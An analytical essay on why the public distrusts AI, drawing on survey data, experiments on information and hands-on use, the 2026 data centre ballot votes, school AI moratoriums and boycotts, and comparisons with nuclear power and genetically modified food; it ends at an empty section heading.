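If someone rejects a company's chatbot but would welcome the same one from her public library, she dislikes the company. She has some objection to the product itself if she would refuse it from the library too. Ordinary polls can't distinguish these cases, because the best-known AI products come from companies that most people distrust.

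An experiment could separate distrust of AI companies from distrust of AI itself by describing the same service, such as answering questions about housing benefits, in four versions. Either a large technology company or a public library would run the service, using either AI or ordinary software with hand-written answers. Each participant would see one version and rate how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The table shows invented averages for three possible results.

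| What people dislike | Company, AI | Library, AI | Company, ordinary software | Library, ordinary software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| The technology | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in a company's hands | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The company's AI gets a 3 in every row, so a study of that version alone couldn't show why people object to it. In the last row, people accept AI from the library and ordinary software from the company, and object only to AI from the company. This would fit people who think AI gives a company power that its other products don't. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the researchers would also need to ask participants who they thought had built the library's software, because anyone who assumed the library had bought it from OpenAI would be judging the company.

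Existing studies only partly answer whether distrust of AI companies leads people to reject the technology. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compares Chinese users of ChatGPT with users of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and also measures trust in China's central government. The comparison is useful because the two products do similar work and have very different owners. But they also differ in quality, and people chose which to use, so a difference in trust may not be due to the owner.

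Doctorow's critics objected to his use of Ollama even though it ran on his own computer and sent nothing to an AI company, so the usual complaints about money and data don't explain their reaction. They could still object that a company had built the model and trained it on other people's writing. A better test would be a model trained by a university on work whose authors had agreed to its use and been paid. If critics accepted that model, it would show that they objected to the industry, but anyone who still refused it would need another reason.

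## Whether knowledge and use make people more favourable

The deficit model is the view that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. If this is true of AI, opposition should fall as a country gets used to AI, people who know about it or use it should like it more than people who don't, and teaching people about it should make them more favourable.

Most people find it plausible that knowing more about AI makes people more favourable to it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more or less. In each group, between 64% and 74% answered "more". All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

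### Awareness, use and concern since 2022

Americans have become much more familiar with AI without becoming more favourable to it. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of people in Pew's surveys who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026. Chatbot use also grew, yet people are more concerned about AI than they were in 2022.

These figures don't show that familiarity causes dislike either. Awareness rose by seven points between 2022 and 2023, when concern jumped, then by another 15 points afterwards, while concern stayed flat. Having heard a lot about AI is also a poor measure of knowledge, since someone can hear every day that AI might take their job without learning anything else about it.

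Age differences are a bigger problem for the deficit model. The table combines figures from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) with McClain and Park's figures for concern.

| Age | Use chatbots % | Heard a lot about chatbots % | Expect AI to be bad for society % | Not sure % | More concerned than excited % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 66 | 66 | 48 | 8 | 55 |
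| 30–49 | 61 | 52 | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 42 | 35 | 38 | 12 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 23 | 20 | 35 | 21 | 59 |

Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, have heard the most about them and are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Older people are more often unsure, which explains part of the difference. But among people who expected either a good or a bad effect, 77% of the under-30s expected a bad one, compared with 68 to 70% in the older groups. On the question about concern, however, people over 65, who use chatbots the least, are the most negative.

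Concern about AI did not fall in every age group where chatbot use rose. Between 2024 and 2026, use among people aged 50 to 64 rose by 17 points and their concern fell by nine. Among the under-30s, use rose by 11 points, but concern rose by 16. The exact numbers are uncertain because Pew changed the wording of its question about use during this period and the age groups are smaller than the full sample. But if using chatbots strongly shifted people's general attitude in one direction, concern should have moved the same way in both groups.

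Young adults may be worried partly because of what they have learned about AI. The facts are not all reassuring, although the deficit model assumes they are. For example, a student who sees a chatbot write a decent essay in ten seconds may become more anxious about getting her first job. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. They are about as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity (20%) as that chatbots help it (25%), while older adults more often say that chatbots help.

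### Why non-users stay away

Pew asked people who never use a chatbot whether each of five possible reasons for not using one was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason % | Minor reason % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60 | 23 |
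| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54 | 24 |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45 | 30 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 26 |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3 | 11 |

Teaching people to use chatbots would directly remove only one of these reasons, not knowing how, which 29% of non-users called a major reason. Information could affect the others too. Some people may have no interest in chatbots because nobody has shown them one that does anything they need. But people who read about how companies handle personal information could easily become more worried. Many people don't know that chatbots can make things up, so non-users who doubt their accuracy may understand them better than some users do.

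Two-thirds of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Only 5% thought it very likely.

### Why users are more favourable

People who use AI like it more than people who don't, although the country as a whole hasn't become more favourable to it as use has spread. The table shows summer 2026 results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Light users had used AI up to "a few times" in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

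| Answer | Non-users % | Light users % | Heavy users % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the country | 9 | 14 | 29 |
| AI will be bad for the country | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| AI will be good for education | 14 | 23 | 44 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68 | 69 | 69 |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 64 | 60 | 60 |

Heavy users are much more optimistic about AI's overall effect and about education. In the centre's spring survey, 72% of them also expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Yet the three groups are almost equally pessimistic about jobs and privacy. This may be because someone who uses a chatbot can see that it explains algebra well, but not what happens to her data or her neighbour's job.

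Even where users and non-users hold different opinions, use may not be the cause, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it. This is called selection. Suppose that 500 people like AI, 500 dislike it, and using it never changes anyone's mind. If 80% of those who like AI and 20% of those who dislike it are users, then 400 of the 500 users like it, as do 100 of the 500 non-users. A pollster would find that 80% of users and 20% of non-users are favourable, even though use had no effect.

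Now suppose AI becomes hard to avoid at work, and 60% of the people who dislike it start using it. There will then be 700 users, 57% of whom like AI. Opinion among users will have worsened even though opinion in the whole population is unchanged. Selection can therefore explain both why users are more favourable and why a large increase in use has barely improved the national figures.

The Annenberg figures weakly suggest that some people stopped using AI because they disliked it. The centre surveyed mostly the same people in the spring and again in the summer. Over those months, the share of non-users who expected AI to be bad for the country rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. Among all respondents it hardly changed. The share of people who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. If people who disliked AI stopped using it, that would have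 made the non-users more negative and the remaining users more positive. Each group has only a few hundred people, though, so some of the change could be chance.

Other surveys have found the same association between familiarity and approval. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a study by Horowitz and colleagues that found people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving vehicles and robotic surgery, but not autonomous weapons. People can also oppose a technology because they understand it well.

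### People who know less but want AI more

In most of their seven studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. They measured participants' AI literacy, meaning what they actually knew about AI rather than what they thought they knew, and compared it with their AI receptivity, or how inclined they were to use it.

In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Their ratings were about half a point lower, on average, for every ten more questions they answered correctly. In a study of 401 online workers, people with lower test scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. General knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology and a desire for independence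 didn't explain the difference.

Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries, using 2021 data. Their figures imply that a country with twice the AI literacy score of another was about six percentage points less receptive to AI. After they adjusted for income, education and life expectancy, the difference was closer to four points. The literacy score was based on measures such as AI job titles and online programming activity, so it reflects a country's technology workers more than what an ordinary citizen knows.

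The researchers think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks judging a joke requires a sense of humour will be amazed when software does it, and her awe makes her want to use the software. If she knows software can find patterns in jokes without finding them funny, she will be less impressed.

If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and it did. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to make the key decisions in ten tasks. Half of them considered tasks that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The rest considered more mechanical tasks from the same fields, such as checking the outlet's sources. People who knew more about AI were less willing to let it do the human tasks and more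 willing to let it do the mechanical ones.

These results contradict the deficit model on willingness to use AI, but not on opinions of it. Participants who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they were more afraid of its impact on humanity and thought it less capable and less ethical. Eagerness to use AI can go together with a poor opinion of it, as it does among adults under 30.

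*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the researchers' summary for marketers, describes people with high AI literacy as more critical and more focused on ethical concerns. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same people rated AI as more ethical. The summary also warns that education could reduce adoption by making AI seem less magical. It might, but Tully and colleagues only measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of teaching them. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways the studies missed.

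### Experts and the public

Experts on AI are far more positive about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts from 2024. Pew found the experts among people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences on subjects from engineering to ethics. Of the experts who responded, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

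Experts were more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country. Under the deficit model, this is because they know more and so have fewer unfounded fears. On some questions, though, experts were about as worried as the public. Among experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% to 33%).

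The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between expert women and women in general, 12% of whom were positive. Men and women at these conferences may work on different parts of AI, but a difference in knowledge seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

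Self-interest is another possible explanation, since 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. About 60% of both university experts and the public had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. A salary may make people more trusting, or people who trust the companies may be more willing to work for them.

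Self-interest also needn't mean bias. An AI researcher and a cashier could both be right about how AI will affect their own careers, and each might then judge its effect on the country by what they expect for people like themselves. Experience could add to the difference, since a researcher mostly uses AI tools that she chose and can switch off, whereas a job applicant may have been rejected by AI software. Pew's comparison can't separate these explanations, and people who are already enthusiastic about AI are more likely to make a career of it.

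Some of the disagreement over AI is about values. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 scenarios involving AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario's overall value. Two people who agree about how dangerous and how useful something is can therefore still disagree about whether it is good, and more facts wouldn't settle that disagreement.

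### Messages about AI and the environment

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, recruited through Prolific, that tested whether information changes attitudes.

Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that AI technologies "such as ChatGPT" use a lot of electricity, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much as Ireland does in a year. Each message came in two versions, one citing a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article. A control group read nothing.

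The table shows how far each message moved the average answer compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to 100. "Weak" marks effects that were statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for participants' traits, such as age and trust in the news.

| What people rated | After the positive message | After the negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
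| AI's effect on humanity | No clear effect | −10.5 |
| AI's effect on their own life | No clear effect | −5.7 (weak) |
| AI's effect on their own work | No clear effect | −5.7 (weak) |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | No clear effect | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 (weak) |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | No clear effect |
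| Planned use of chatbots | No clear effect | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | +8.0 | No clear effect |

Each message had a large effect on the belief it addressed. The control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average, which is slightly positive, compared with about 29 and −21 for the people who saw the messages. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

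The negative message lowered people's rating of AI's effect on humanity about a third as much as it lowered their rating of its effect on the environment. The positive message had no detectable effect on the humanity rating. But the messages also differed in scope. The positive one was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general and named ChatGPT, so readers could reasonably have seen it as more relevant to humanity. Because of this difference, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show that bad news about one aspect of AI affects people's broader opinion more than good news of the same kind does.

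The researchers conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". That fits the results for thermostats but not for chatbots, which people planned to use less after the negative message. In both cases, people responded to the product they had just read about.

One result doesn't fit this pattern. Reading about efficient buildings made people more likely to say they would pay for a chatbot, and Brodeur and colleagues suggest that consumers put the two technologies in one category. If so, good news about one kind of AI can make people more favourable to another. However, the message didn't increase people's planned use of chatbots, and the finding about paying was one of many secondary results, so it could be due to chance.

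On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who read any of the messages also rated themselves four or five points less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Learning one fact about a subject can evidently make people notice how little they know about it. The experiment measured all these reactions straight after participants read the messages, so it can't show how long they last.

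### Hands-on experience

Trying AI for a task usually makes people more positive about using it for that task. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) describes language learners who practised speaking with an AI. Beforehand, 60% called themselves sceptical or unsure about AI. Afterwards, 75% had become more positive and 82% agreed that AI could be useful for speaking practice. But only 52 people answered both times, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

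*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people whether they would prefer to talk to a chatbot or a human listener, then assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience. Support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it, but the conversation changed preferences even among people who hadn't. The study is better evidence than a survey would be that experience itself can change what people want, because it didn't depend on enthusiasts volunteering. However, it covered only one use of AI and a short conversation.

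Lessons about AI tend to make opinions more detailed, but not necessarily more favourable. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that children who built their own chatbots in a workshop learned more about AI and became more aware that chatbots make things up, but also came to think more highly of what AI can do. Other lessons aim to make people more careful, and can succeed even if they lower trust in AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that reading a general warning beforehand helped participants resist a chatbot that tried to change their views.

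### Which opinions information changes

Information mostly changes the belief it is about and opinions of closely related products and policies. A message about efficient buildings increases support for subsidising them, and practice with a language tutor improves opinions of language tutors. *Understanding support for AI regulation*, a 2025 analysis of survey data, is consistent with this. It found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information knew more about European regulation, but that their support for regulation depended more on trust and perceived risk.

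When positive information changes people's specific opinions about AI in experiments, their general attitude towards it changes little, if at all. The two also seem fairly independent outside the laboratory. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, a very large change for four months. Over the same period, the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

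## Votes, boycotts and bans, compared with nuclear power and genetically modified food

A backlash against AI involves action that takes effort and that other people can see, such as collecting signatures to keep a data centre out of a town. Someone who only tells a pollster that AI worries them has expressed an opinion. Low approval doesn't always lead to a backlash, as with automated phone menus, which most people dislike but don't protest against. A few hundred determined residents can also create a backlash without low approval, and stop a building that most of their neighbours hardly think about.

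### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). According to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, and the overall vote against data centres was 77%. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states instead of ten. She also reports that a campaign group backed charter changes against the largest data centres in ten Ohio cities and villages and won every vote, several with more than 70%.

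These results are a weaker guide to national opinion than a poll would be, because towns that would welcome a data centre have little reason to hold a vote on one. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organised.

National surveys show that opposition to data centres is widespread and that much of it is new. Polling by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71% were against and 21% in favour. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that views also worsened in Pew's surveys after January, though many people were unsure or knew little about data centres.

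Two surveys from early 2026 found different levels of opposition to local data centres, nearly all because only one offered a neutral answer. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed in March and about a quarter were in favour. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 49% were opposed and 21% in favour in the spring, but respondents could also say that they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, about 73% were opposed in Gallup's survey and 70% in Annenberg's. By the summer, opposition in the Annenberg survey had risen to 61% of all adults, and support had fallen to 14%.

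### Whether the target is AI

Most opponents of data centres give local reasons. When Gallup asked for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned nearby quality-of-life problems such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Campaigners used the same arguments. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters backed a permanent ban, and Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that the measure's stated aims were to protect air, drinking water, health and utility rates.

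The blogger Andy Masley accepts these answers as sincere. He estimates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI itself, and notes that worry about AI barely changed while support for data centres fell sharply. Americans also like Google, Amazon and Microsoft when pollsters ask about each company separately, and they are happy to have Amazon's warehouses nearby. He thinks years of alarming news stories explain the opposition better, and that some of those stories were wrong. One widely repeated figure, that data centres had raised electricity bills by 267%, was the rise in a wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a nuclear plant in New York that had closed. Masley has often written in defence of data centres, and he admits that this conclusion would suit him.

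Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Researchers at the University of Virginia asked 809 American adults how they would feel about a new data centre, distribution warehouse, nuclear power plant or landfill site within ten miles of their home, with each person randomly assigned one of the four. People viewed the nuclear plant more favourably than the data centre, and they liked the warehouse best and the landfill least. They also thought data centre developers were the most likely to break promises and hurt the community to get ahead. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the researchers conclude that people who judge a data centre "are passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

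The experiment doesn't quite show that AI was the problem. Its results offer a more ordinary explanation, which is that people expected the benefits of a data centre to go elsewhere. They expected the least benefit for their own town and the most for the country, a pattern that appeared for no other facility. Of the people who considered a warehouse, one in three brought up jobs without prompting, all of them favourably. Only 15% of those who considered the data centre did so, and a fifth of that 15% were sceptical. To isolate the effect of AI, the experiment would have needed another group to consider a building of the same size, with the same few jobs, that was used for something else. A poll that Masley cites comes closer. It found an "AI data center" less popular than a traditional one, although people may have assumed, correctly, that the AI kind is much bigger.

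Other evidence also favours the local explanation. Heavy users of AI oppose nearby data centres about as much as people who never use it, which suggests that the opposition isn't mainly about AI itself. But higher electricity bills don't fully explain it either. In a survey described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 66% of people expected a data centre to raise electricity prices, yet average support was almost exactly neutral. Effects on quality of life explained more of the opposition than electricity prices did.

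Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a poll of 6,872 registered voters in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home. The poll was run by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI companies. The result counts against the local explanation, because most opponents can't have been reacting to noise from a data centre nearby. They could still fear that a developer will pick their town next, but a general suspicion of AI and its owners probably makes them readier to believe the worst. A constant dislike of AI can't by itself explain a sudden rise in opposition. It may explain why stories about water use turned people against data centres much more than similar stories would have turned them against car factories. The votes were mostly against specific harms, and dislike of AI added to the opposition.

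### Schools, a speech and "no AI" labels

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of AI within hours of each other. New York City stopped it for a year through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. This covers about 600,000 children (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles paused generative AI on school devices for a year for all of its roughly 378,000 students. Software now blocks the tools on their laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

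New York's exceptions suggest that its rules target particular uses of AI rather than the technology as a whole. Pupils with disabilities and pupils learning English keep their assistive technology, coding and robotics lessons continue, and teachers may use AI to plan lessons but not to grade. Distrust of the industry also played a part. ABC News' *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* (2026) quotes the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as saying that tech companies want people to think AI in early education is inevitable and necessary.

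Both districts first banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their bans within the year. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, explains that the first bans came from officials startled by a new product, whereas by 2026 parents and teachers had formed organisations. In New York, these groups had already forced the city to withdraw a more permissive draft. A quiet reversal would be much harder this time because the groups will still be there when the year-long moratoriums end.

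The closest thing to a protest against AI as a whole happened at a graduation ceremony in the spring of 2026. Gloria Caulfield, a Florida property executive, told the graduates that AI was the next Industrial Revolution, and they booed her. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* describes the video going viral. She hadn't named a product or company, so the students can't have been objecting to a particular one. But they were about to look for work, and "the next Industrial Revolution" may have sounded to them like a forecast of unemployment. Booing also takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence of strong conviction than attending committee meetings for a year.

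Boycotts have usually had narrower targets than AI as a whole. The language-learning company Duolingo faced an early one in the spring of 2025, after its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Angry customers said online that they were deleting the app, mostly because of concerns about jobs and the quality of the lessons. That summer Duolingo still had about 40% more daily users than a year earlier. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, citing among other things a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. People could comply by switching to a rival chatbot, so the campaign's target was OpenAI.

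Promises of "no AI" tend to rule out only some uses of it. The soap brand Dove pledged in 2024 never to use AI to represent real women in its advertisements, but the pledge would allow it to forecast soap sales with machine learning. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets its members mark a book "Human Authored" even if they used AI to check the spelling. Such promises suggest that sellers think some customers will pay for human work, but they are weak evidence that those customers want AI to disappear.

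### What people want done

Americans agree about regulating AI to an unusual degree. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 9% opposed them. The poll also found that 77% wanted companies either to slow down (47%) or to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems (30%). In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of Democrats (80%), independents (61%) and Republicans (58%) said it had done too little.

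Broad public support for AI standards does not guarantee a law. People can support "standards" in a survey without giving anything up, and two people who do so may want very different ones. Few voters choose a senator mainly for her views on AI, so a politician can often ignore a demand that most of the public shares. Fortune (2025) made a similar point after the elections of November 2025. Critics of data centres did well, but no exit poll could show whether the issue had decided anyone's vote.

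A company can release a chatbot without asking anyone in Ohio, but to build a data centre there it needs land, electricity and usually the consent of a local council. This gives opponents a chance to block construction. Hostility to AI has few other outlets, so it probably focuses on data centres.

A single objection can still be enough to stop a law. In Maine, both chambers of the legislature passed an 18-month halt to the largest data centres, which would have been the first state ban. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, explain that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for the town of Jay, which had lost its paper mill and had approved a data centre on the site. Elections can reopen the question, and the next governors of Maine and Georgia, Hannah Pingree and Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. Political groups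 funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the 2026 races with little success, as Ruddock reports. President Trump has defended the industry, according to Levy (2026) in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

A backlash can also have effects without any new law. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026, by Heatmap's count. Estimates of the value of projects that opponents have blocked or delayed vary widely, even on the National Security Institute's pages, which give both $68 billion and more than $100 billion. Neither figure shows how much less computing power AI companies will have, because a company that is blocked in one county can build in another.

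AI safety advocates, who worry mainly about powerful systems escaping human control, disagree about why people oppose data centres. Masley, who counts himself among these advocates, says that some of his allies see the opposition as a revolt against reckless progress. If they are right, the protesters are natural partners, since stopping construction would also slow the training of more powerful models. Masley thinks it would be a mistake for the movement to assume such hidden motives, though he concedes that politicians might persuade opponents of data centres that the fight had always been about something else. *The American people really hate data centers*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly stresses basic grievances, such as a feeling that host towns don't get their fair share.

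An alliance between safety groups and local protesters would be fragile if Masley is right. A different cooling system, or a site 200 miles away, would satisfy a resident who fears for her water supply, but neither would make any model safer. Safety groups would also risk their credibility by repeating claims about water and bills that turn out to be wrong, and they need people to believe them about dangers that are much harder to check. They can avoid most of these problems by working with protesters only on shared demands, such as disclosure of what a company plans to build.

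### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how local objections can grow into rejection of a whole technology. In the 1950s many governments promoted it as clean, modern energy. Some of the first large protests opposed particular sites. At Wyhl in south-west Germany, winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would spoil their climate. Protesters occupied the land in 1975, and the plant was never finished. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and caused no known deaths. In 1986 the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive dust over much of Europe.

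The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the idea of technological stigma from the case of nuclear power. A technology is stigmatised when people avoid it, and whatever they associate with it, more than its measured risks explain. Accidents start the stigma, news coverage spreads it, and it then extends to things that share the technology's name but had no part in the accident. When Slovic's team asked Americans what came to mind when they heard about an underground store for nuclear waste, danger and death were among the most common answers. Hospitals came to call "nuclear magnetic resonance" scans magnetic resonance imaging, or MRI, partly because the word "nuclear" worried patients, even though the scans involve no radioactivity.

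Yet patients went on accepting X-rays and radiation treatment for cancer. Slovic found that people thought medical radiation less risky and more beneficial than nuclear power, even though experts didn't rank the risks that way. People evidently didn't reject radiation as such, since they accepted it from their doctors but not from power companies.

Countries with similar fears of nuclear power adopted very different policies. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed starting a completed reactor, and it never ran. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in 2023. France kept building and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, utilities were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident because costs had risen sharply and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Public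 hostility added to the industry's problems but did not cause the whole decline.

Stigma can also fade, though for nuclear power it has faded slowly and only partly. In Gallup's surveys since 2001, opposition to a local nuclear plant has been as high as 63%, and it was still 53% in March 2026.

### Genetically modified food

Europeans were willing to buy GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled, lower-priced purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. Later that year, American GM soya began arriving already mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. That March, the British government had already admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. As a result, people put little trust in official assurances about GM food.

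Newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food", and campaigners destroyed trial crops. By 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. They also dropped the tomato purée, which customers had been choosing freely and nobody had found anything wrong with, because the stigma applied to GM food as a whole. European governments approved no new GM crops from the late 1990s until 2004. Today European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

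The same Europeans accepted genetic modification in medicine. People with diabetes had been injecting insulin from modified bacteria since the 1980s, with hardly any protest. In the 1996 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, people supported genetic tests and medicines much more than modified food. George Gaskell and colleagues, in *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), found that people would accept some risk if a use seemed helpful and morally acceptable, but that moral doubts were enough to make them reject it. The split remained in the 2010 Eurobarometer, where about six in ten Europeans disagreed that GM food should be encouraged, while a similar share approved of gene therapy. The questions differed, because people could approve of gene therapy on condition that strict laws governed it. This probably made support for medicine look stronger by comparison, but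 wording alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

In the United States, by contrast, low approval has had hardly any effect on policy. Most participants in the 2013 survey by Scott and colleagues opposed GM food, yet more than 90% of the maize and soya that American farmers grow is genetically modified. American supermarkets mostly didn't compete to remove GM ingredients as European ones did, and no American scandal had damaged trust in food regulators as badly as in Europe. Vermont did require labels in 2016. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that opposition there then fell by 19% compared with the rest of the country, perhaps because people worry less about something they can avoid.

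### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The medical exception also applies to AI. Of 13 areas in the Annenberg surveys, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to do good than harm. But insulin was protected only partly by its usefulness. Patients also got it from a doctor, under the name of a drug, and had no reason to connect it with genetically modified soya beans. People who hear about an AI drug hear the same term, and sometimes the same company name, as people whose employers have just replaced them with AI.

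AI is harder to give up than GM food was. British shoppers could avoid GM soya without tasting a difference, and its main benefits had gone to farmers and seed companies. Half of American adults now use a chatbot, and many of them say it helps their work. They would lose that help if they gave it up, so a mass boycott is much less likely. Using AI also gives people a reason to want limits on it instead of abolition, even though it hasn't made Americans fond of the technology.

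Supermarkets could also keep genetically modified food away from shoppers more easily than any business can keep AI away from people who dislike it. A few chains decided what most of Britain ate, and a laboratory could test whether a bean contained an altered gene. AI reaches people through thousands of apps and employers, and no test can reliably show whether a designer used it. A "no AI" label therefore depends on the seller's word and on a definition of AI that may or may not include spellcheckers.

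Data centres are more like nuclear power plants than genetically modified food, because they too need a site, a grid connection and neighbours who tolerate them. But a country that decides against nuclear power loses its engineers and suppliers within a generation, whereas a town that bans data centres can still use AI that runs in another state. Nuclear power also had a widely known disaster at Chernobyl, and AI has had no accident on that scale. If it has one, the history of nuclear power suggests that people will distrust AI in hospital scanners and weather forecasts as well as the system that failed.

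## How to communicate about a beneficial use of AI

Information about a use of AI mostly changes opinions of that particular use. A hospital can't repair the AI industry's reputation by explaining its new scan-reading software well, but the explanation is enough for the hospital's purposes, because patients only have to decide whether they accept the software on their own scans. The same is true for a weather service with a new forecasting model or a museum that wants software to transcribe old letters.

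A good explanation can also make people less favourable towards a use of AI. If the software misses more tumours than doctors do, patients who understand this ought to object, but a communicator who measured only approval would consider the explanation a failure.

### iNaturalist's generative AI grant

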